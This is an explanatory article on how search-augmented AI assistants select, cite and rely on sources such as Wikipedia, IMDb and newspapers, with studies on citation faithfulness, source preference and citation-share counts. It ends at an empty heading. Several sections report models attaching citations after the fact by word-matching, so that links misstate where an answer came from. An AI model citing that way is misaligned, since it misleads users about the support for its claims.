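# How AI assistants cite Wikipedia, IMDb and the press, and how far those citations can be trusted

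## What does it mean for an AI answer to be grounded in a source?

A search-augmented assistant is a chatbot that looks up web pages while it composes an answer and usually links to some of them. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity can all do this. These assistants are built on language models, programs that learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. Many of their links lead to newspapers, magazines, Wikipedia (an encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit) or IMDb (a database of films, television programmes and the people who make them). Anyone who registers with IMDb can contribute data to it.

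A statement in an AI answer is grounded when it is based on an identifiable outside text, such as a Wikipedia article or a news story, rather than on what the model learned in training. Readers can check the statement against that text, but it may still be false, because the text may be wrong or the answer may misreport it. A test for one of these errors will not catch the other.

### Retrieval and memory

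The usual technique for grounding is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives a model retrieved text to answer from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system combined the knowledge stored in the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, with a searchable copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words.

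A retriever turned each question into a list of numbers, compared it with a similar list for every passage, and picked the closest matches. A generator then read the question together with each retrieved passage and wrote an answer. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* was approximately

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages *z*. Each passage contributes the probability of the answer given that passage, weighted by how well the passage matches the question. Other things being equal, an answer that several passages favour beats an answer that only one favours. Nothing in the sum discounts a passage that merely copies another.

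Retrieval made answers considerably more accurate. On a standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system gave the exact expected answer 44.5% of the time, against 36.6% for the best model in their comparison that answered from its parameters alone. But the system also drew on its parameters when it had pages to read. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer, it still produced that answer 11.8% of the time.

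A cited answer can include sentences the model wrote from memory, and these look the same as sentences taken from a page. Nelson Liu, then a Stanford graduate student in computer science, said in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) that readers have no easy way to know how much of a response comes from the search results and how much from the model itself. The two can also differ in content. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) points out that the texts a model learned from are not necessarily the texts it looks up.

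Current assistants search the live web, and in most setups the model decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, Claude searches for recent news, current prices and details about people that may have changed, but answers questions about established facts directly. Google says Gemini also judges whether a search would improve the answer and, if so, writes one or more queries, processes the results and returns a response with links. OpenAI's options range from a single quick lookup to "deep research", which can run for several minutes and draw on hundreds of sources. The pages returned depend largely on the search backend, the index and ranking system that supplies them.

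### What a citation contains

A citation in such an answer links a passage to a web address. In Google's example for developers, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship and gets a two-sentence answer. The sentence about Spain beating England 2–1 links to Al Jazeera, and the sentence about Spain's record fourth title links to UEFA, the sport's governing body in Europe. The underlying data for each link also includes the page title and the positions of the characters the link covers.

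OpenAI notes that models often consult more pages than they cite, so the visible links are often only a selection. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) found that asking the same question again can produce a different set of cited sources.

Anthropic's citations also include up to 150 characters of the cited text, but this snippet may support only part of a claim. In the company's own example, the answer gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's date and place of birth as April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites Wikipedia. The snippet includes the date but cuts off partway through a list of Shannon's professions and doesn't include his birthplace. The article may well give the birthplace further down, but a reader who sees only the snippet can confirm only the date.

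### From the statement to the fact

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant when Dora Quillane, an actor invented for this example, was born. The assistant answers "1979" and links to an IMDb biography, a Wikipedia article and a newspaper profile. All three pages exist and give 1979, but Quillane's entry in the register of births, which none of them cites, gives 1976.

The answer depends on a chain that runs from the statement to the link, the page, the page's own sources and the fact itself, and any part of that chain can fail.

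A statement has to have a definite meaning before anyone can check it. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until the reader knows who "he" is and what date is meant. The citation also has to be attached to the statement it supports. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spends in a coma. The answer has five citations attached to the words "novel" and "the choice", but none to "three months", which is what the user wanted to know.

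The link can fail because the model made up the address, or because it attached the claim to the wrong document among those it retrieved. In Quillane's case, the link might lead to a page about another actor with the same surname.

The cited page may differ from the statement, or it may have contained the statement once and since changed. It may also be out of date. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by an AI model, in 2025. Klonick and DiResta reported in August 2026 that Grokipedia had apparently not updated any article since April 24, and that more than 13,000 suggested corrections were stuck in its queue. An outside analysis estimated that its pages had appeared in roughly 356,000 citations across AI systems. Readers of those answers could not have told from the link that the encyclopedia was no longer being updated.

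It is harder to see where a page got its information, and the three links to Quillane's birth year may lead back to one source. Suppose that the newspaper took 1979 from press notes in which a publicist had taken three years off Quillane's age. IMDb's form for adding the date asks contributors for links to public records, printed publications or official documents, and the newspaper profile is a printed publication. A Wikipedia editor, looking for a respectable reference, cites the same profile. Nobody has been careless by the rules they were given, but all three pages rest on the same press notes.

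Suppose each of the three pages has a one in ten chance of getting a birth year wrong. If all three had looked it up separately, the chance of all three being wrong would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, and the chance of their agreeing on the same wrong year would be lower still. If the other two copied the newspaper, the reader would still see the same three links, but the chance of all three being wrong would be one in ten, the same as with a single link.

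The problem gets worse if a second newspaper later copies 1979 from Wikipedia and an editor adds the newspaper's article as a further reference. This is circular sourcing, in which two sources seem to confirm each other although one copied the other, and it has happened in real cases. An independent source would help, such as the register or a school record from before Quillane had a publicist.

### Reliability, suitability, faithfulness and correctness

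People often ask whether a citation is "good" as though this were one property. There are at least four.

Reliability is how often a publisher or page is right, judged independently of any one AI answer. A newspaper with a corrections desk and a long record of accuracy is still reliable in this sense if it prints the wrong year in one article.

Suitability is whether a type of source is good enough for the type of claim it supports. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid that scores each pairing of subject area and publication type from 1 to 5. A personal blog may be good enough for an everyday cooking question but not for a medical one, however careful the blogger is.

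Faithfulness is whether the cited page supports what the answer attributes to it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test that puts "According to the page" in front of the statement and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree. The page need not contain the same words. Their example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A Wikipedia paragraph gives his date of birth as February 25, 1943, and the album's release as November 1968. The statement passes because, although the paragraph doesn't give his age, a reader can calculate it from the dates.

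Correctness is whether a statement is true, whatever the answer cites for it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left correctness out of their test, along with the quality of the source. "According to the newspaper profile, Dora Quillane was born in 1979" passes easily, even though the year is wrong.

The table applies the four terms to invented answers about Quillane. The newspaper in it is one that usually gets its facts right.

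| Invented answer | What the answer cites | Reliable? | Suitable? | Faithful? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1976 | The register of births, which gives 1976 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Born in 1979 | The newspaper profile, which gives 1979 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Born in 1976 | The newspaper profile, which gives 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Born in 1976 | An anonymous fan's post, which gives 1976 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
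| Quillane's asthma drug has no side effects | The newspaper profile, which repeats the actor's remark | Yes | No | Yes | No |

In the third row, the assistant gives the right year, perhaps from its training, but cites a newspaper page that contradicts it. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) treats this as a gap in faithfulness, which is distinct from factual correctness. A user who opens the link and believes the newspaper will end up with the wrong year.

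These faults appear to be largely separate in practice. Seo and colleagues scored 761,495 citations from ten models on faithfulness, on suitability, and on whether the page's purpose fitted the question (an advertisement is a poor fit for a factual query). They found that 0.42% of citations failed all three tests, the share expected if the failures were unrelated. Even a thorough check of the links against their pages would therefore have passed many unsuitable sources.

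Papers use different terms for whether a source supports a statement, which causes confusion. Seo and colleagues call this fidelity, Rashkin and colleagues call it attribution, and Wallat and colleagues call it citation correctness. Wallat and colleagues reserve "faithfulness" for a stricter standard, under which the page must support the statement and the model must also have relied on the page to produce it. Their example is the statement that Berlin is the capital of Germany. A model may have learned that fact in training, and only look for a retrieved page to cite after writing it. If it picks a page that names the capital, the citation is correct but not faithful, because the page played no part in the answer. The model might instead pick a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, in which case the citation is also incorrect.

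The stricter standard matters to anyone who wants to know how the model works. A reader with a browser cannot apply it, because a sound citation looks the same in both versions. The reader can still check faithfulness in the ordinary sense by comparing the statement with the page.

### Primary, secondary and tertiary sources

Librarians sort sources by their distance from the original information. Ohio State University's *Primary, Secondary & Tertiary Sources* gives the usual three categories. A primary source is firsthand, such as a diary, a marriage licence or a set of data. A secondary source restates, analyses or interprets primary material. A tertiary source, such as Wikipedia or another encyclopedia, condenses what others have already published. Colorado Mesa University's *Finding Primary, Secondary, & Tertiary Sources* adds databases to the tertiary group, where an IMDb biography assembled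 from published references fits naturally.

Whether a source is primary or secondary depends on the claim. Wikipedia's no original research policy gives the example of a military historian's book about the Second World War, which is secondary for the war but primary for the author's own service in it. Similarly, the profile of Quillane is a primary source for what the reporter saw in the interview, but secondhand at best for the birth year, because the reporter did not witness the birth.

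Ohio State University warns that even primary sources, including eyewitness accounts, are not necessarily accurate. A clerk can make a mistake in a register, for example. The advantage of a primary source is that fewer people have had the chance to introduce an error. A reader who relies on a tertiary source takes on the mistakes of all the sources behind it, and often cannot see where they were introduced.

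None of this applies to references that the model has made up. Language models without a search tool, including early versions of ChatGPT, commonly produced broken links and titles of works that do not exist. Wallat and colleagues consider these relatively easy to spot, and one click is often enough. A real but weak source is harder to catch because the page opens, has a familiar name at the top, and shows the same year as the answer. To find the mistake about Dora Quillane, a reader would have to open all three pages, notice that two of them rely on the third, and then look for a document that the assistant never cited.

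## How does an assistant choose the pages it cites?

The assistant that gave Dora Quillane's birth year as 1979 could have failed to cite the register of births for several reasons. It might never have searched for official records. The search backend might have ranked the register's website below dozens of fan pages, or the website might have blocked the assistant. The assistant might also have read the entry but linked to the newspaper instead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic document the main steps from a question to a set of links, but they disclose little about why their assistants choose one page over another.

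### From the question to the search results

The model first decides whether to search, and the companies describe this decision only loosely. The most exact rule in OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* is that ChatGPT may search when a question would benefit from current information. Users can also tell it to search. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) found that, of about 600 prompts, ChatGPT searched for 98.6%, Google's AI answers for 99.7% and Perplexity for all. The prompts were designed for a study of citations, so everyday conversation probably triggers fewer searches.

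The model then turns the question into search queries, which Google calls "query fan-out". In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model sends several related queries at once, including "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". ChatGPT can also search in rounds. OpenAI gives the example of a researcher who asks about new cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results, and then search for one of the drugs by name with "CHS-114 conference 2025". The results of the first search therefore influence what the assistant looks for next.

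The wording of these queries strongly affects which pages the assistant finds. A search for "Dora Quillane age" would mostly bring up celebrity biographies, while "Dora Quillane birth record" would be more likely to find the register. Personal details can also change the query, so two people who type the same question can get different sources. If ChatGPT's memory feature is on and a user has mentioned being vegan, a question about nearby restaurants may become a search for vegan ones.

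Next, the search backend ranks the results. Google's AI answers use the same index and core ranking systems as its ordinary search. ChatGPT sometimes sends queries to outside search providers. OpenAI says it ranks results using "multiple factors" intended to help users find relevant, reliable information, but it doesn't list the factors or their weights. An outsider therefore can't tell whether ChatGPT would rank a reliable page that answers half the question above a doubtful page that answers all of it.

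### Which pages an assistant can reach

Many pages never enter the ranking. To appear in Google's AI answers, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear with a snippet of its text, and its site must be included in the AI features through Search Console, Google's tool for website owners. In June 2026, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a test of a switch that lets owners opt out. A site that opts out loses all links from the AI answers, but Google says it won't use the choice to rank the site in ordinary search. Similarly, to be eligible to appear in ChatGPT's answers, a site must admit OAI-Searchbot, the program OpenAI uses to collect pages.

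Paywalls and commercial agreements also affect what an assistant can read. Fortune (2024) reported that before launching ChatGPT search in 2024, OpenAI made agreements with media companies including The Atlantic, The Wall Street Journal and Vox to include their content in results. OpenAI also named the French newspaper Le Monde as a partner in its announcement. Reddit, a large discussion forum, has licensing deals with OpenAI and Google, reportedly worth $60 million to $70 million each, according to Klonick and DiResta. Without such a deal, an assistant may find it easier to read a free rewrite of a newspaper investigation than the original.

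Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can further limit which sites the assistant draws on, by listing up to 100 to allow or up to 100 to block. OpenAI's sample code for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide allows sites such as PubMed and the World Health Organization, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Someone using a product built this way couldn't tell from the answer that Wikipedia was blocked.

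After a search returns results, OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, can open a page and search within it. A developer can turn off live access, which limits the model to stored copies. A reader who follows the link may then find a newer version of the page than the one the model used.

Only some of the retrieved text reaches the model. OpenAI lets developers set the amount to low, medium or high, but doesn't promise a particular number of sources. With recent versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude can write and run code that filters the results before they enter its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The companies have disclosed little about how they cut pages into passages and choose among them.

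Research systems show more clearly what this step can involve. Wallat and colleagues split Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each question, a word-matching program picked 30 chunks and a second program reordered them. The model received only the top five, so it could not use the other 25.

### Links that come after the statement

A model can write a sentence from memory and find a page to cite afterwards, as in the Berlin example. Some systems do this by design, an approach Wallat and colleagues call generate-then-retrieve. The model answers without looking anything up, and the system then searches for supporting pages. Other systems retrieve pages before the model writes, but still add the links in a separate search afterwards. A third type has the model write the answer and the citations together. This approach is the most likely to produce links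 that show where a statement came from, but it doesn't guarantee that they do.

Commercial assistants may mix these methods. Google said in its 2025 developer documentation that its models "identify more supporting web pages" while a response is being generated, which allowed it to show a wider range of links. Some of the linked pages may agree with the answer without having contributed to it, and Google doesn't mark which ones.

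Adding citations late has practical advantages. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during writing with adding or checking citations after drafting, using four datasets. Citing after drafting covered more of the answer, with competitive accuracy, while citing during writing favoured precision but covered less and took longer. In both cases, citation quality depended mainly on retrieval quality.

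When an assistant adds citations after writing its answer, its search for support tends to find pages that agree with the answer. If a model answers from memory that Quillane was born in 1979, it will look for a page with that year and find the newspaper profile. The register, the only document that could have corrected the answer, is the least likely to be cited because it gives a different year.

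Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and they tested for it in Command R+, which Cohere had trained specifically to answer from documents with citations. They collected the model's cited answers to questions from real users. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, typically two to four tokens long, added it to a different document, and asked the question again. Adding "emperor penguin" to the end of an unrelated page doesn't make that page evidence about which penguin is the biggest, so a model that chooses citations based on what a page means should ignore the added phrase.

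Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the phrase was in a randomly chosen document, 57% when it was in a document the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% when it was in a document the model had cited for something else.

These figures probably overstate how often the added words caused a citation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control, counting how often the model cited the document with no words added. For documents that the answer already cited elsewhere, it did so 100% of the time. A high raw count for such documents is therefore not evidence that the added words had an effect, and some of the 55% may also be citations the model would have made anyway.

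In the cleanest version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan added four words from the model's answer to a passage it had retrieved but not cited. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of statements in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on other web pages. Qwen2.5-7B is far smaller than Command R+ and cites in a different format, so the gap between these rates and the earlier 57% can't be attributed entirely to better method.

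In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

The test shows that a few matching words can be enough to change which passage the model cites. It doesn't quite prove that the model knew the answer all along and never used the passages. The model could have read the answer in the passage about Ledger, then cited the wrong passage because the wording matched. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage did contain the words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

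They also tested three search agents built from the same Qwen model and trained with rewards for reaching correct final answers. This training didn't improve the agents' citations. Two agents moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often on one set of questions. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, but it gave every model the same five passages, so it can't rule out a benefit when the agents do their own searching.

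Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B, for what causes it to cite a document. They ran each question twice, once with a one-line document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values made the model more or less likely to cite. In their example, the question is about the capital of Uganda, and the useful document says it is Kampala. The model's internal values for "Uganda" in the question carried a signal that the same name had appeared in the document, and changing that signal was enough to restore or remove the citation. The values at the position of the answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected.

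A matching name is a poor reason to cite a page, since a list of Quillane's films and the register both contain the name. The experiment covers only one small model and very short documents, so larger assistants may work differently.

### When the pages disagree

If an assistant retrieves both the register and the newspaper profile, it has to decide how to handle the two birth years. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how the named source of a claim affects which version a model picks. They tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families.

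Schuster and colleagues used invented entities and sources, because the models' training data might have included facts about real people or opinions about real publishers that would affect the results. They started from 373 fictional people, places, organisations and other entities, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. Both versions were meant to be equally plausible. They attributed the descriptions to made-up newspapers, government agencies, private individuals and social media accounts, such as @GrantedMortal7505.

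Each model saw two tables that disagreed and had to choose answer A or answer B. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave to each answer, first without sources and then with them. The source preference for a pair is

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

where the probabilities of A and B add up to 1. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source, and 0.65 when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media account. The source preference is then 0.15, or 15 percentage points in favour of the agency. Averaging over all the pairs, with the tables in both orders, removes the effect of a model's habit of picking whichever answer comes first.

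All 13 models favoured a description with a source over one marked as having none. Overall, they ranked government sources first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the models ranked both government sources and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Most of the models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when it was offered, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question.

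A model's answer about which source is more credible does not reliably predict how it will behave. In 38 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the behaviour was significantly opposed to the stated preference.

The ranking also proved easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against two identical tables from social media, and varied how the second copy appeared:

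| Social media side of the conflict | Average shift in preference | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two accounts | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table, with both accounts named | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two copies of the table, from the same account | 30.0 points | Social media |

Naming a second account beside the first had little effect, but showing the same table twice reversed the ranking, even when both copies came from the same account. This is a problem for Quillane's birth year. A model might favour the register over the newspaper if it saw each once, but 1979 appears three times on the web and 1976 only once.

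Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then retrained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They trained one copy of the model to give the same probabilities when it saw a table twice as an untouched copy gave when it saw the table once. The training also penalised the trained copy for departing from the untouched copy where nothing was repeated.

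The model was trained on newspapers and individuals as sources, and tested on government agencies and social media accounts, with an added instruction to consider credibility. Before training, repeating a table without a source shifted the model's preference by 45.9 points in conflicts with a government agency. After training, the shift was 9.55 points, or 79.2% smaller. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency when nothing was repeated. In conflicts between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

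It is encouraging that the method also worked on types of source absent from the training, but the result covers only one small model answering multiple-choice questions about neat tables. On the web, copies differ in wording and length, and some claims are repeated because people checked them for themselves. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether their remedy works under those conditions. They also don't treat the models' ranking of sources as correct, since governments can be wrong about things an individual witnessed.

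### Being cited and shaping the answer

A page can appear among the links without having much effect on the text. Zhang, He and Yao call the first of these selection and the second absorption. They measured absorption by comparing the cited pages with the answers of ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity. Each page received an influence score between 0 and 1:

influence = 0.20 × repeat citations + 0.15 × early position + 0.20 × paragraph coverage + 0.25 × word similarity + 0.20 × phrase overlap

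The first term is highest when the answer refers to the page three times. The early position term is higher when the page is first mentioned near the top of the answer. Paragraph coverage is the share of the answer's paragraphs that mention the page. The last two terms compare the vocabulary of the page and the answer, and the two- and three-word phrases they share.

| Assistant | Average citations per prompt | Average influence per page |
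|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.88 | 0.271 |
| Google | 12.06 | 0.058 |
| Perplexity | 16.35 | 0.065 |

ChatGPT cited the fewest pages, and each had more influence on the answer. This may be partly because an answer with 16 sources has less room for each than an answer with seven. Assistants often cited news articles, but the average influence of those articles was 0.073, against 0.214 for encyclopedia pages. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that answers about politics often cited sources where anyone can publish, such as Reddit and personal blogs, but reflected their content less closely than that of other sources.

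Zhang and colleagues call their score a proxy. It measures how closely an answer resembles its sources, so it can't show how the answer would have changed if a page had been missing. The register of births could supply the most important fact in an answer about Quillane and still score close to zero, because a date is only a few characters long. Encyclopedia pages might score well partly because the models learned from Wikipedia in training and write in a similar way, whether or not they used the cited article. A news article behind a paywall could score badly if the researchers' software retrieved only its opening lines.

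### Reddit's two falls

In September 2025, ChatGPT abruptly began linking to Reddit much less often. Semrush, which sells marketing software, tracked more than 230,000 prompts every week for 13 weeks for *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025). It found Reddit in close to 60% of ChatGPT's responses in early August and around 10% by mid-September. Wikipedia fell from roughly 55% to less than 20%. Klonick and DiResta report Reddit's fall as being from about 10% to 2%, because they measure its share of all citations rather than the share of responses that cite it. A response with ten links, one of them to Reddit, counts fully towards Semrush's figure but only one-tenth towards theirs.

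The most popular explanation was a change at Google. Around September 11, Google stopped supporting "num=100", a setting that let automated tools request 100 search results at once. If ChatGPT or one of its suppliers had relied on this setting, it would have lost access to pages further down Google's rankings, including many from Reddit.

Sergei Rogulin, who leads Semrush's work on AI visibility, doubted that this fully explained the drop. Only about 34% of Reddit's Google rankings were in positions 21 to 100, which seemed too few to account for such a large fall. Rogulin thought OpenAI was trying to avoid citing a few sites too heavily, which would also make ChatGPT harder to manipulate. The 34% figure is weak evidence, because it covers all the search terms Reddit ranks for rather than the queries ChatGPT sends. Wikipedia's share held steady in Google's AI Mode, but that fits both explanations,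 because Google doesn't need the setting to search its own index. OpenAI did not publicly explain the change.

Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell again in August 2026, even though OpenAI was paying to license Reddit's content. Promptwatch, a firm that tracks which sites AI assistants cite, put the average share at 3.83% from July 18 to August 7 and 0.52% from August 14 to 17, a drop of 86%. The decline began on August 8, the day ChatGPT changed aspects of its query fan-out.

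The timing suggests that the new fan-out caused the drop, but Promptwatch's co-founder Klaas Foppen said the firm could not rule out a fault in its data collection, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations*. Over the same period, Promptwatch also recorded falls of 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode, which a change inside ChatGPT would not explain. Reddit told Axios that the drop had "no meaningful impact" on its business, because AI models send it little of its traffic.

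The explanations place the cause at different steps: the queries, the results available from the backend, a decision to spread citations more widely, or the measuring equipment. Outsiders see only the answers to prompts they chose themselves, which may not resemble what ordinary users ask. OpenAI's developer tools can also list every page the model consulted, including those it didn't cite. If Reddit were missing from both the consulted pages and the citations, the cause would lie in the search or in access to the site. If it were missing only from the citations, the model would be finding Reddit's pages and leaving them out. But the developer tools may not behave exactly like ChatGPT, and nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the searches of August 7 and August 8 to compare them.

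## Which sources do assistants cite in practice?

Outsiders can ask an assistant thousands of questions and count the links in its answers, but they can't see why it picked a page. Published figures for Wikipedia's share range from 0.6% to about 55%, partly because the assistants differ and partly because the studies measure different things. Some researchers count links, others count answers that cite Wikipedia, and one widely repeated figure covers only the ten most-cited sites.

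### One site, three percentages

The figures for Reddit's fall differed for the same reason. Sielinski uses "citation share" for a site's share of all links and "prevalence" for the share of answers that link to the site.

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions about film actors with eight links each, and five of the answers include one link to IMDb. IMDb's citation share is 5 out of 80 links, or about 6%, but its prevalence is 50% because it appears in half the answers. If the ten most-cited sites received 20 of the 80 links in total, IMDb's share of the links to those sites is 25%.

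The figures that have caused the most confusion are shares of the citations that went to the ten most-cited sites, not shares of all citations. They come from Profound (2025), which sells companies tools for tracking and improving how often AI assistants cite them. It counted the sites cited by ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) between August 2024 and June 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Mostly Source Wikipedia; Google AI Overviews Mostly Source Reddit* (2025) listed Wikipedia as ChatGPT's top source at 47.9%, and Reddit as the top source for Perplexity at 46.7% and for AI Overviews at 21%. *Where Do Search LLMs Get Their Data?* (2025) wrongly reported that ChatGPT "draws nearly half its citations from Wikipedia".

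Profound's tables, updated in August 2025 and covering 680 million citations, allow a check. On Perplexity, Reddit received 6.6% of all citations, and the top ten sites together received 14.2%. Dividing 6.6 by 14.2 gives 46.5%, which matches the published 46.7% apart from rounding. The same sum works for the other two assistants:

| Assistant | Most-cited site | Share of all citations | Top ten sites combined | Share of top ten, recomputed | Share of top ten, published |
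|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Wikipedia | 7.8% | 16.3% | 47.9% | 47.9% |
| Perplexity | Reddit | 6.6% | 14.2% | 46.5% | 46.7% |
| Google AI Overviews | Reddit | 2.2% | 10.3% | 21.4% | 21.0% |

Wikipedia accounted for about 8% of ChatGPT's links and 0.6% of those in AI Overviews. It was not in Perplexity's top ten.

Profound examined about 730,000 US ChatGPT conversations from October to December 2025 that each contained at least one citation. Wikipedia received 5% of the citations and appeared in 18% of those conversations. But only about 18% of all ChatGPT conversations triggered a web search, so Wikipedia links probably appeared in roughly 3% of the total. Links to any site appeared in 12.6% of first answers but only 3.0% of twentieth answers.

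Profound and Semrush both sell services that help companies appear in AI answers. Their counts may still be accurate, and they are far larger than any academic audit, but outsiders can't check how the two firms chose their samples. ChatGPT's ten most-cited sites in Profound's first count include G2, which reviews business software, and NerdWallet, which covers personal finance. That suggests the sample contained many questions about things to buy.

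### Wikipedia, IMDb and the news

Allaham and Diakopoulos give the most detailed academic count in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). They took 712 questions that people had asked AI systems (175 about politics, 257 about health and 280 about the environment). Their software entered each question on the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. Of the 2,848 responses, 91.2% cited at least one source.

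Wikipedia came first with 3.6% of all citations. PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, had 3.3%, the publisher's site ScienceDirect 2.1% and Reddit 1.6%. The highest-ranked news outlets were The Guardian with 0.67% and the American broadcaster PBS with 0.46%. Wikipedia's share of the 25 most-cited sites was 15.2%. That figure could easily mislead readers in the same way as Profound's.

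The sources assistants cite depend heavily on the kind of question. States United, a US organisation that works on elections, collected nearly 1,000 AI answers about voting in six states. Wikipedia received more than 12% of the links in the 2026 part of the study and was the main source for questions about candidates. ChatGPT mentioned the state's own election website in only 39.4% of responses, and Google's AI did so in 55.6%. For professional questions, LinkedIn was the most-cited site in Profound's data, according to Axios' *LinkedIn is becoming a top source for AI chatbots* (2026).

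| Count | Assistant | Wikipedia's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profound, August 2024 to June 2025 | ChatGPT | 7.8% | All citations |
| Profound, August 2024 to June 2025 | Google AI Overviews | 0.6% | All citations |
| Profound, October to December 2025 | ChatGPT | 5% | All citations |
| Profound, October to December 2025 | ChatGPT | 18% | Conversations with citations |
| Semrush, before mid-September 2025 | ChatGPT | About 55% | Responses |
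| Semrush, after mid-September 2025 | ChatGPT | Less than 20% | Responses |
| Semrush, July to October 2025 | Google AI Mode | 2–3% | Responses |
| Semrush, July to October 2025 | Perplexity | About 0.8% | Responses |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Four assistants combined | 3.6% | All citations |
| States United, 2026 | All those tested | More than 12% | All links in election answers |

ChatGPT cites Wikipedia far more than Google's AI products or Perplexity do, even after the drop in September 2025. Comparisons between rows that use different measures mean little.

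No published count appears to give a separate figure for IMDb. It isn't among Profound's ten most-cited sites for any assistant, so its share of all citations is at most about 0.6% on ChatGPT, 0.5% on Perplexity and 0.4% in AI Overviews. It is also missing from Allaham and Diakopoulos's top 25, but that list covers subjects far from film, such as vaccines. Profound's figures combine all subjects, so IMDb could still be among the most-cited sites for questions about actors like Dora Quillane without appearing in either list.

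News outlets look unimportant in such rankings, partly because citations to the press are split among hundreds of individual sites. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, grouped sites by type instead. They put 614 questions to the web and app versions of four Chinese assistants (Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen), repeated each question three times, and analysed 160,860 citations.

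| Type of site | Share of citations | Number of sites |
|---|---|---|
| News media | 28.8% | 676 |
| Industry portals | 24.1% | 810 |
| Social media and independent creators | 16.4% | 68 |
| Company websites | 12.9% | 6,589 |
| Online shops and booking sites | 7.6% | 285 |
| Encyclopedias | 5.7% | 54 |
| Government | 4.5% | 1,225 |

News sites together received five times as many citations as encyclopedias. But the average encyclopedia site received about 169 citations and the average news site about 68, so a ranking of individual sites would favour encyclopedias.

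Government sites' share of citations also varied by subject, from 14.7% in answers about law and 8.2% in healthcare to 1–4% in most consumer subjects. Ownership may also affect which sites are cited. In the Doubao app, 28.6% of all citations went to one site, which Zhen and colleagues link to Douyin, a video platform that, like Doubao, belongs to ByteDance. Semrush similarly found YouTube and Google's own sites among the most-cited sources in Google's AI Mode.

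Zhen and colleagues work for companies connected with Aidso, a tool that monitors AI search, and they based their questions on 21 industries, from beauty treatments to hotels. Their figures describe commercial questions on the Chinese web, and there is little reason to expect ChatGPT to cite sources in the same proportions.

### Pages written by AI

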